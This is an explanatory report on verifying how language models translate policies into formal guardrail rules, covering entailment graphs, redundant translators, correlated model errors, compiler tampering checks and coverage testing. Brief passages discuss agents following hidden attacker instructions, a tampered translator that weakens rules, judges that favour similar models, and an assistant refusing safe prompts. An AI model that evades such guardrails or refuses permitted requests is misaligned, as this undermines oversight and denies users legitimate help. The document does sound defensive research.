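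An outside test of the roundtrip check was less encouraging. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), Singh, Ganguly and colleagues compared several ways of detecting wrong formalisations on 488 examples. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen correct formula above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The roundtrip check scored 0.578. FormalAlign, an earlier method that estimates how well a text and a formula correspond, scored 0.752, and a model the researchers trained on solver-labelled examples scored 0.950.

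Singh and colleagues counted a formula as wrong if it wasn't equivalent to one reference formula. This standard is imperfect because some references left out a constraint that the text clearly stated, so a better formula counted as an error. In an audit, a model judge accepted 26 of 58 formulas that differed from their references. Some of those verdicts were probably right and others too lenient. When the researchers replaced the reference with the majority view of three model judges, the trained model lost its advantage, scoring 0.679 compared with 0.778 for an untrained judging model.

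The roundtrip check can miss a dropped condition, which helps explain its low score. Suppose the first step drops a condition from the airline's policy and produces B ∨ F ∨ I. The second step accurately describes this formula in English, and the third accurately translates the description back into B ∨ F ∨ I. The solver confirms that the two formulas are equivalent, so the check passes a rule that lets any insured customer cancel for any reason. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

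The source text is used only to produce y₁, unless the formulas disagree. If the second and third steps were perfect, every formula would pass, even one written for a different policy, so better models could make the check less useful. The check probably works as well as it does because a source text that is hard to formalise often leads to a formula that is hard to describe. Comparing x′ with x would address the weakness directly, and Amrollahi and colleagues suggest adding such a check to the repair loop. That comparison would still depend on a model reading English.

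### Ordering candidates by strength

A judge that compares a whole rule with a whole sentence has to find every difference between them. Acar and Goldweber narrow the question by using a solver to compute the difference between two candidate rules, so the judge only has to decide whether the source text permits that difference.

A model first writes ten candidate formulas for one statement. The solver merges those that are equivalent and works out which of the others imply which. The result is an entailment graph, in which arrows lead from stricter rules to more permissive ones. For the airline, part of the graph might be

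(B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C → B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C) → B ∨ F ∨ I.

A guardrail needs a sufficient rule, one that allows only what the policy allows. The search for one starts from the strictest candidate and follows the arrows for as long as the next rule is still sufficient. On an arrow from u to v, the extra cases that v allows are

v ∧ ¬u.

Every case v allows is either one u already allowed or one of these extra cases. So if u is sufficient, v is sufficient exactly when the policy permits all the extra cases.

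For the first arrow, the extra cases are (B ∨ F) ∧ ¬C, which covers customers who booked recently or whose flight the airline cancelled, and whose reason isn't covered. The policy lets them cancel, so the search moves on. For the second arrow, the only extra case is

I ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬F,

an insured customer with an uncovered reason, an older booking and a flight that is still running. The policy forbids this cancellation, so the search stops at the correct rule. The condition that could slip unnoticed through the other two checks has become the question put to the judge.

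The judge receives both candidates and the difference between them as formulas, together with the source text and some background. It describes the difference in English and looks for a case that breaks the source requirement. The search moves along an arrow only if at least three of five votes favour it, so uncertainty leads to a stricter rule.

In one logged example, a server had to be of a particular type and on a particular kind of network under certain settings. The more permissive candidate accepted configurations that left the server type or the network blank. The judge identified this and rejected the step in all five votes.

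A second search works in the opposite direction to find necessary rules, which are those that follow from the policy. It starts from the most permissive candidate and moves to a stricter one only if the policy guarantees v ⇒ u. If the two searches end at different rules, the candidates leave the cases between those rules unsettled.

### A logging rule with two readings

In Acar and Goldweber's simplest example, the source text is an AWS requirement for API Gateway, a service through which programs call other programs: "All methods in Amazon API Gateway stage has logging enabled." A stage is a deployed version of an interface, and its methods are the kinds of request it accepts. M means that the stage has at least one method, and L means that every method it has has logging enabled. The model's ten candidate formulas fell into four groups of logical equivalents. Four candidates were equivalent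 to M ⇒ L, and three were equivalent to M ∧ L.

| Stage | M ∧ L | M ⇒ L |
|---|---|---|
| Has methods, and all keep logs | accept | accept |
| Has methods, and some keep no log | reject | reject |
| Has no methods | reject | accept |

M ∧ L is the stricter rule. The extra cases that M ⇒ L accepts are

(M ⇒ L) ∧ ¬(M ∧ L) = (¬M ∨ L) ∧ (¬M ∨ ¬L) = ¬M,

which are the stages without methods. The judge found nothing in the text to suggest that such a stage complies, so the search for a sufficient rule stopped at M ∧ L. In the other direction, the judge had to decide whether the text guarantees that a stage has methods. It doesn't, so that search stopped at M ⇒ L.

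The formula ¬M therefore identifies the ambiguity, which the owner of the requirement can resolve by deciding whether a stage with no methods complies. A reviewer who had only a numerical measure of disagreement (1.846 bits for these ten candidates) would know that the candidates differ but not what to ask the owner.

Choosing the largest group would give M ⇒ L, which is unsafe here because AWS treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation. M ⇒ L is still a reasonable reading of "all methods", because in logic a statement about all members of an empty set is true. The graph gave the intended rule because the search keeps the stricter candidate unless the text justifies a more permissive one.

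### Twenty cases judged by an expert

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 published requirements for AWS configurations. For 44 of them, all ten candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared each method's choice with a reference formula. The researchers had established what each requirement meant in practice by deploying compliant and noncompliant configurations.

| Method | Matches the reference | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
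|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same judge without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority vote selects the largest group of equivalent formulas. In the self-consistency method, a model receives all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. The version without the graph uses the judge to check whether each candidate is sufficient, then selects the most permissive one that passes.

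With a perfect judge, the versions with and without the graph would give the same result. In practice, the version without it made five unsafe choices and in six cases rejected every candidate, even though the reference was among them. In three cases the judge's answers were inconsistent, because it approved a permissive rule and rejected a stricter rule that implies it. The comparison is small, but it uses the same model and candidates throughout, so the improvement must come from asking about differences.

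A larger study used 152 statements, made up of the original requirements and altered versions of them. Majority vote chose a more permissive rule than the graph did for 23.7% of the statements, self-consistency for 22.4%, and the judge without the graph for 17.8%. These figures assume the graph's choices are correct. To check those choices, Acar and Goldweber had a model review them and then inspected the 13 it flagged.

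Three of the 13 were unsafe because the judge wrongly accepted a step. Two involved the same requirement, that an encryption setting must be "ENABLED". The chosen rules also accepted "enabled" in lower case, which doesn't turn encryption on. The third involved a requirement for functions whose code is written directly in the configuration file, which ended with "(Node.js and Python only)". The judge interpreted this as limiting where the requirement applied, so the rule allowed such functions in other programming languages, which AWS doesn't accept. Acar and Goldweber call the judge's reading defensible.

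In the other ten flagged cases, none of the candidates was sufficient, so the search should have reported that it found no rule. But the software treats the strictest candidates as sufficient without checking them, so in all ten cases it returned a rule that was too permissive. Acar and Goldweber count these cases as abstentions and report that 98.0% of the choices were safe. If the returned rules are counted instead, 139 of the 152 choices were safe, or 91.4%, which is the more relevant figure for a guardrail that installs whatever it receives. Nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model had not flagged, so both percentages may be too high.

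The missing check also matters when all ten candidates are equivalent, as they were for 44 of the 64 original requirements. The graph then has one rule and no arrows, so the software returns that rule without using the judge.

### What the theorem assumes about the judge

Acar and Goldweber prove that the selected rule is sufficient if the judge is sound, meaning that every check it accepts is true. They verified the underlying mathematics in Lean. The theorem holds regardless of the quality of the candidates, since a poor set can only make the result stricter or leave no rule at all. The judge may also reject some true checks, which makes the result stricter too. However, the theorem requires a check on the starting candidates that the current software leaves out.

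Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model is sound. For the 20 cases, Acar and Goldweber treated the expert's formula as the exact meaning of the source text and used a solver to verify the 30 checks that the judge had accepted. Of these, 22 were true and one was false. The other seven depended on facts that nobody had formalised, so the solver couldn't decide them. In the false one, the judge had examined one function at a time and missed a second function that violated the requirement. The error didn't affect the final choice.

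One error in 23 is about 4%, but a sample this small is also compatible with a true error rate of 20%. The judge's votes were unanimous on about 86% of its checks, but a model can be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, judged the steps and reviewed the choices, so the same misreading could have affected all three tasks.

### What each method trusts

| | Back-translation in NGAC-IR | Roundtrip check | Entailment graph |
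|---|---|---|---|
| What a model compares with the source | Each rule, written out in English | Nothing, unless the formulas disagree | The difference between two candidates |
| What software or a solver does | Writes out the rule and looks for suspicious wording | Decides whether the two formulas are equivalent | Orders the candidates and computes their differences |
| What makes an accepted rule safe | The judge notices every discrepancy | The first formalisation was already right | The starting candidate is sufficient, and the judge accepts no false step |
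| What happens to a dropped condition | The check found 1 of 4 | It passes if the later steps preserve the omission | The judge is asked about it if another candidate kept the condition |

The graph method gives the model the narrowest question to answer but needs the most model calls. The 20 cases took 555 votes, about 28 per requirement, not counting the work of writing the candidates. NGAC-IR's judge needed one call per rule and checked all 1,148 rules in about three minutes on the group's own server. For a long manual, an organisation might use back-translation throughout and build graphs only for rules that control payments or sensitive records.

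All three methods start from a statement that a person or program has already extracted from the policy. If the airline's translator never extracted the requirement that customers confirm a cancellation, the methods would have no rule to write out, no formula to translate back and no candidates to order. NGAC-IR's wording checks can find a missing rule only within a sentence the system has already processed.

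Back-translation could also supply the check that the graph software leaves out. Before the search begins, the airline could write out the strictest candidate in English and compare it with the policy. The airline would do better to have a person make this comparison, because it requires judging a whole rule, which the same judge did badly without the graph. Each requirement would usually have only one or two such candidates to read.

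## Redundant translations and shared errors

The entailment graph turns differences between candidate rules into questions for a judge. In a simpler design, several translators each turn the policy text into a rule, a solver compares the rules, and the guardrail installs one only if they are all equivalent. The protection this gives depends on whether the translators make mistakes independently.

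### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of three translators gets 5% of clauses wrong, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three get the same clause wrong is

0.05³ = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. The chance of installing a wrong rule is lower still, because the three wrong rules would also have to be equivalent. All three are right about 86% of the time (0.95³), so a person would have to settle most of the remaining clauses.

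Now suppose that a fifth of each translator's errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence that all three misread in the same way. That cause affects 1% of clauses. On the other 99%, each translator still errs independently about 4% of the time, which keeps its total at 5%. The chance that all three are wrong becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04³ ≈ 0.01,

or 1 in 100. Two more translators would cut the independent figure to about 1 in 3 million but leave this one at 1 in 100. Redundancy still helps, since a single translator is wrong in 1 clause out of 20, but almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared errors.

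The airline's carelessly worded sentence could easily cause a shared error, because its condition about covered reasons could apply only to insured customers or to everyone. If three translators all apply it to everyone, they put the bracket in the same wrong place and the solver reports that their translations agree.

### Three translations of a chatbot's answer

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that is built on this idea. It checks what a chatbot tells people about a policy, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The details and results below come from a later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

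The service first builds a policy model, which is a set of variables and logical rules. It splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each. Software then combines the passages and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Customers can inspect, test and correct the model before using it.

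Later, when the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion, using the policy model's variables. For example, under a park's admission policy, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that entry is allowed.

For each such pair, a solver counts how many of the three translations imply "if the premise holds, so does the conclusion" without contradicting the premise. By default, all three must do so. If too few do, the service reports an ambiguous translation and shows two versions, with a case that is possible under one but not the other. If enough translations agree, the solver checks the claim against the policy model and marks it valid only if the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules.

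Three models translate the chatbot's answer, but the service translates the policy text only once. Suppose the airline's policy model contains B ∨ F ∨ I, which omits the condition about covered reasons, and the chatbot tells a customer, "You have insurance, so you can cancel." If all three models translate this sentence correctly, the solver will approve a false statement with full confidence.

### What "over 99% soundness" measures

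An and colleagues tested the service on 377 correct answers and 186 answers it should not approve, all to questions about 59 documents. They made most of the 186 by removing, negating or combining the conditions in correct answers. Three runs gave 1,689 verdicts.

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
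| Two of three translations agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| All three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Three judging models agree, no solver | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approves. Soundness is

1 − wrong approvals / all verdicts = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%.

The denominator of soundness includes every verdict, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers that the strictest setting approved, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. The score also depends on the mix of answers, and at the same error rate, a test containing only bad answers would give a soundness of 98.2%. An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers wanted to know how often a request would lead to a wrong approval. They report recall beside it because a service can raise its soundness by abstaining.

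The test used policy models that the service had generated automatically and nobody had corrected, and it did not assume that anybody had accepted them. The correct verdicts came from the documents, so a mistake in a policy model counted against soundness if it led to a wrong approval. But "over 99% soundness" does not mean that over 99% of the rules match the documents. An error in a clause that no question concerns does not affect the figure. A rule that is too strict may lower only recall, although it also lowers soundness if it leads the service to approve a false refusal, such as "You can't get a refund".

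Requiring agreement among the three translations cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals by nearly half. If the 27 had come from independent translation errors, the three translations would almost never have agreed on a wrong approval. Some of the remaining 10 may come from errors in the policy models, which all three translations share.

In a smaller study, An and colleagues used an airline's real refund policy and 62 test statements. The uncorrected policy model led to 2 wrong approvals and a recall of 25%. After several hours of human correction, there were no wrong approvals and recall rose to 45.5%. The lack of wrong approvals is weak evidence of soundness, because the service should have rejected only 18 of the statements and about two-thirds of the tests were not held out from the correction work. One fault was the loss of an exception to the rule that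 denies refunds to passengers who miss a flight that operated. A later section of the policy allows these refunds in special circumstances, such as when the airline denied boarding.

AWS used a different term, "verification accuracy," to advertise the service in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Accuracy usually means the share of all verdicts that are right. By that measure, the strictest setting scored 42.4% in An and colleagues' test because it withheld approval from most correct answers.

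### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers had the same hope for redundant programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

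Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked without discussing the project, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed.

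But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. In one of these faults, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of 180 degrees and forgot that the angle could also be zero.

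Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so different people get them wrong. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also cautioned that the result came from one application and did not make N-version programming useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 predicted. Many programs computed the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which can be different.

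Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting corrected for faults found in only one program, but a group still failed when at least two of its programs shared a fault.

### How often language models share mistakes

Using the same model several times gives the least protection against shared errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and 27% when one model wrote all three. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases such as minimum and maximum values, a concern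 for policies with limits like "$500 or less".

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that set, sharing a developer or an underlying architecture raised agreement by only 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

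Models also tend to make the same errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two replies is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

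n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56. Those three judges are worth only 1.4.

In the earlier arithmetic, when a fifth of the translators' errors have a common cause, the correlation between any two translators is about 0.19, close to the figure for the open models. At a correlation of 0.56, the common cause would account for more than half of the errors, and all three translators would be wrong in about 1 clause in 35. This is only an illustration, because judging replies is a different task from translating policies. Two wrong judges choosing between two replies also always agree, whereas translators can be wrong in different ways, which a solver would detect.

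Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different families reduces shared errors. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues also found no such advantage among frontier judges from different providers. Combining frontier and open models provided the most independent information in their study, but the three frontier judges alone voted more accurately on one of its two datasets.

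It is better to measure the errors that particular translators share than to rely on their brand names. The airline could have each one translate clauses that already have approved formulas, then count the clauses that several get wrong. Even 300 clauses without a joint error would show only that the rate is probably below 1%, so establishing a rate as low as 1 in 8,000 would take far more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that the measurement has to be repeated whenever a model changes.

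### When the translator and the agent are related

An airline might use the same model to translate its policy into guardrail rules and to run its help-desk agent. A rule that wrongly allows a cancellation does harm only if the agent attempts that cancellation. Suppose the translator and the agent each read 5% of clauses as more permissive than they are. If their errors are independent, both misread 1 clause in 400. If they always misread the same clauses, both misread 1 clause in 20, and the guardrail fails on every clause the agent misreads.

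Shared errors are also harder to notice. If the agent and the translator both read a clause as stricter than it is, the agent refuses the customer and the guardrail never blocks a call, so the guardrail's log shows nothing unusual. If the translator were unrelated to the agent, some misreadings would appear as conflicts between the agent and the rule, which staff could investigate.

Research on judging models suggests that this risk is real. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. A different translator should reduce the risk, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing one from another developer is not enough. The choice of translator matters less when the agent is following an attacker's hidden instruction, because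 it may then attempt a forbidden call even if it read the policy correctly.

### A second compiler as a check on the first

Compiler researchers also use a second tool to detect deliberate tampering. Someone can corrupt a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The corruption exists only in the executable, so the compiler's source code looks harmless. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect this attack.

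In the simplest case, an executable A supposedly comes from source code s, compiled by an earlier copy of the same compiler. The check uses a second, trusted compiler T:

1. T compiles s, which gives an executable X.
2. X compiles s, which gives an executable Y.
3. A trusted program compares Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will usually contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But both should behave as s specifies, so they should give identical output when they compile s. If Y matches A, then A corresponds to its source code. Wheeler proved this with an automated theorem prover and applied the method to GCC.

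The proof assumes that T contains nothing hidden that would affect the result, and that T gives s the meaning that the programmers who wrote s relied on. The compiler that s describes should also produce the same output every time it is given the same input. A match does not show that s itself is harmless, so someone still has to review s.

Wheeler explains that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine the method, because two unrelated compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying backdoor by accident. They may well share an ordinary bug, which the check could then miss.

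A similar check for policies could look for a translator that somebody had altered to weaken certain rules. A second, separately developed translator would translate the same text, and a solver would compare the results. The second translator would need to be free of the same tampering, which might be hard to establish if its developers had trained it on the first one's outputs. Both would also need a common vocabulary, since the solver can't compare rules about different facts. Somebody would have to check that vocabulary separately, because if it lacked a term for a covered reason, both translators would omit the condition.

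The greatest obstacle is that policy text has no exact meaning. Two honest translators can disagree about an ambiguous clause, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering. An altered translator could exploit this by always choosing the most permissive defensible reading. The method would work better for a policy written in FRETish, where each sentence has one formal meaning. If two separately written converters produced non-equivalent formulas for the same sentence, at least one converter would be wrong.

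## What tests of generated constraints show

Comparing rules from several translators won't reveal a misreading of a clause that they all share. A test instead gives the constraint one case, such as an insured customer whose reason isn't covered, and compares its decision with the answer expected under the policy. Tests work on every kind of constraint, including prompts and trained classifiers that no solver can analyse. What they show depends on who chose the cases and where the expected answers came from.

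### Ten translations that agreed with every recorded decision

Palumbo and colleagues combined several checks in a pipeline that translates the airline policy into rules for FORGE. A model splits the policy into numbered requirements, and every rule must cite the requirement it came from. The pipeline then looks for requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement. A model also back-translates each rule without seeing the policy text.

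Another check covers what the rules assume about the data. For example, a rule may look for the customer's consent in messages labeled as coming from the user, but simulators and other agents can send messages with the same label. The rule could then match the wrong speaker or never match, without producing an error. The pipeline therefore derives such assumptions from recorded conversations and lists them for checking.

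The last check tests the rules' behaviour. The researchers record the agent at work with nothing blocked. For each call that FORGE would have ruled on, a judging model reads the policy and the conversation so far and decides whether the call complies. The pipeline revises the rules until their decisions match the judge's on every recorded call, except those where the judge turns out to be wrong.

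Palumbo and colleagues ran the pipeline five times, using recordings from ten airline tasks. They then installed each set of rules in FORGE and ran the agent five times on each of three other tasks: one booking and two requests to cancel. The reward is the share of the 15 conversations in which the agent succeeded.

| Rules | Task 8 | Task 43 | Task 47 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0.933 |
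| Translation 2 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |
| Translation 3 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |
| Translation 4 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 0.867 |
| Translation 5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0.667 |
| Written by hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |

The five translations had an average reward of 0.893, and five from an earlier version of the pipeline averaged 0.853. Rewards across all ten ranged from 0.533 to 1.000, even though each translation had matched the judge on every decision recorded while the pipeline was building it.

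Seven of the eight failures in the table occurred on task 43, where the translated rules blocked a cancellation that the policy permits. The main fault was essentially the moved bracket, because the rules required a covered reason for every cancellation. Neither the translated rules nor the hand-written ones matched the customer's wording to a covered reason. This caused no failure under the hand-written rules, because they treat a covered reason as only one of several ways to qualify.

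The recordings could not have exposed the fault because they contained three attempts to cancel, and the judge labelled all three as violations, one because the agent hadn't verified eligibility and two because the customer hadn't confirmed. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched those labels equally well. One recording of a customer who was entitled to cancel without a covered reason would have revealed the mistake.

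The translator and the judge were also the same model, so they could have shared errors, but the missing cases are enough to explain this result.

A reward of 1.000 doesn't prove that a translation is right either, because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database, not whether each call followed the policy. Palumbo and colleagues examined 1,368 retail conversations without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer. Thirteen of those still earned full reward. An agent also tests only the rules that its own calls trigger. In most of the main experiment's airline conversations, FORGE refused no calls, so those conversations can't show whether its rules would have stopped a forbidden one.

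### Choosing cases from the structure of a rule

Testers can choose cases that exercise each part of a rule instead of relying on whatever an agent happens to do. Test coverage criteria define how thoroughly those cases must exercise the rule. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) compares the main criteria for aircraft software. The table applies four of them to the cancellation rule, B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C).

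| Criterion | What the cases must include | Fewest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | One case that the rule allows and one that it refuses | 2 |
| Condition/decision coverage | The same, with each condition true in one case and false in another | 2 |
| MC/DC | For each condition, evidence that it can change the decision on its own | 5 |
| Multiple condition coverage | Every combination of conditions | 16 |

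Four digits represent each case, giving the values of B, F, I, and C in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The cases 1111 and 0000 satisfy the two weakest criteria, but a rule that checks only B gives the same results on them as the correct rule.

MC/DC, which aviation standards require for the most critical software, is a compromise between these criteria and testing every combination of conditions. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 cases under MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, the MC/DC minimum is 37 cases, while testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five airborne systems that found two expressions with at least 36 conditions.

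A tester shows that a condition matters by finding two cases that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. Both of the following suites contain such a pair for each of the four conditions.

| Suite | Case | Correct rule | Moved bracket, (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | block | block |
| 1 | 1001 | allow | allow |
| 1 | 0101 | allow | allow |
| 1 | 0011 | allow | allow |
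| 1 | 0010 | block | block |
| 2 | 0010 | block | block |
| 2 | 1010 | allow | **block** |
| 2 | 0110 | allow | **block** |
| 2 | 0011 | allow | allow |
| 2 | 0001 | block | block |

Both suites test I by comparing 0001 with 0011, and C by comparing 0010 with 0011. To test B and F, suite 1 compares 1001 and 0101 with 0001, all cases where the reason is covered. Suite 2 instead compares 1010 and 0110 with 0010, all cases where it is uncovered. The moved bracket gives wrong answers only when B or F is true and C is false, a combination that suite 1 never includes.

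Suite 1 also satisfies MC/DC for the faulty rule, so a tester who used it would see every test pass and the coverage tool report 100% coverage. Four suites of five cases satisfy MC/DC for the correct rule, and only suite 1 misses the moved bracket.

Every such suite catches the other faulty translation, B ∨ F ∨ I. The only pair of cases that isolates C is 0010 and 0011, so the suite must include 0010, the one case that this rule wrongly allows.

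There are only sixteen combinations, so the airline has no reason to test just five. NASA's software engineering handbook describes running the full truth table for complete coverage, and using MC/DC where that is impractical. Testing all sixteen cases against correct expected answers would expose any error in how a rule combines B, F, I and C.

MC/DC also has limits that matter when testing longer rules. It treats a comparison such as "at most $500" as a single condition, so refunds of $400 and $600 can be enough to cover it. The faulty "below 500" rule in AWS's documentation would pass both tests. Coverage also depends on how the rule is written. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that when a decision is divided, covering each part doesn't always cover the whole. If the airline split its rule into separate permissions for B, F and I ∧ C, the cases 1011, 0101 and 0010 would satisfy MC/DC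 for each permission, but the rule with the moved bracket would pass all three.

### Who supplies the expected answers

Suite 2 detects the moved bracket only if someone has worked out from the policy that 1010 should be allowed. If the test software instead ran the faulty rule and saved its output as the expected answer, the rule would pass suite 2 and even a test of all sixteen cases.

Aviation guidance quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues warns that testers who write cases from the code have "a natural tendency" to accept the code's own output as correct, and that they can't discover a requirement the code omits. If the airline's rule has no condition for the customer's confirmation, full MC/DC of the rule won't reveal the gap. In aviation, testers therefore derive the cases and expected answers from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. If the tests missed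 part of the code, the testers write more from the requirements.

The system by Datla and colleagues generates some prompts that should comply with a rule and others meant to provoke a violation. It bases these prompts on the extracted rule, so any misreading of the policy carries over into the tests, as it does with ToolGuard. Many rules also get no tests. A model judged 58.8% of the system's 427 rules testable, but only 33.3% of the rules from the EU AI Act. None of the AI Act rules could be checked from inputs and outputs, so the system wrote no test prompts for them.

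### Terms that only a model can evaluate

The suites above assume that somebody knows whether C is true, but no data field records whether something is "sensitive" or "harmful". A translator can write exact logic around such a term and leave a model to judge whether the term applies.

FORGE supports this with a function that sends text and a question to a language model. Palumbo and colleagues used it with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people. In their example, Alex's manager asks when Alex is free. The assistant's first reply mentions medical appointments and dinner with Alex's parents. Under one rule, a model checks whether the reply gives reasons for Alex's absence. This reply does, so FORGE blocks it. The second reply lists only free and busy times, so FORGE lets it through.

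The logic of this rule is exact, but a reply that hides a reason in clever wording could still go undetected by the model. The researchers don't know how often that would happen under attack. Another of their rules needs no model, because it allows project data to go to a client only after a vice-president's approval appears in the record of events.

The translation also includes the question put to the model. In the OpenClaw rule, that question lists the kinds of reason to look for, including family obligations and emotional state. A solver treats the model's reply as a single true-or-false fact, so it can't check whether the list matches what the policy's author meant by private information.

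### Rules that combine probabilities

A yes-or-no answer also hides how confident the model was. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, present a guardrail that keeps this information. For each term, such as "the request is harmful", a model estimates how likely it would be to answer "True" or "False". PL-Guard converts the two estimates, q(True) and q(False), into a score:

p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False)).

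The scores go to ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities. In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the assistant refused. The model gave a score of 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". A reply counts as an unnecessary refusal if both are true, so the rule's probability is

0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54.

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard told the assistant to answer.

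Because the scores are multiplied, the number of conditions affects the decision. A rule with three conditions that each score 0.75 gets only 0.42 and doesn't apply, even though each condition is scored as likely. A translation can therefore change the policy's effect by splitting one condition into three, even if it preserves every "and". Adding alternative rules has the opposite effect. With eight independent rules at 0.1 each, the probability that at least one applies is 0.57. PL-Guard avoids this increase by acting on the single strongest rule.

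Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. They used Phi-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as the assistant and a Qwen model to score the final replies.

| Method | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 5 (2.0%) | 44 (22.0%) |
| Policy in the prompt | 83 (33.2%) | 0 (0.0%) |
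| Judging model | 13 (5.2%) | 12 (6.0%) |
| PL-Guard | 36 (14.4%) | 1 (0.5%) |

PL-Guard let through fewer harmful replies than the judging model but refused nearly three times as many safe requests. The figures also depend on the scoring method. Searching the replies for typical refusal phrases instead of using Qwen raised the share of safe prompts counted as refused to 34.0% for PL-Guard and 98.8% for the policy in the prompt.

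The researchers wrote the rules themselves with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand, so this experiment doesn't measure automatic translation. The results suggest that a larger vocabulary helps up to a point. Increasing it from 4 terms to 16 cut the share of unsafe prompts answered from 2.0% to 0.5%, but increasing it to 24 brought no further improvement.

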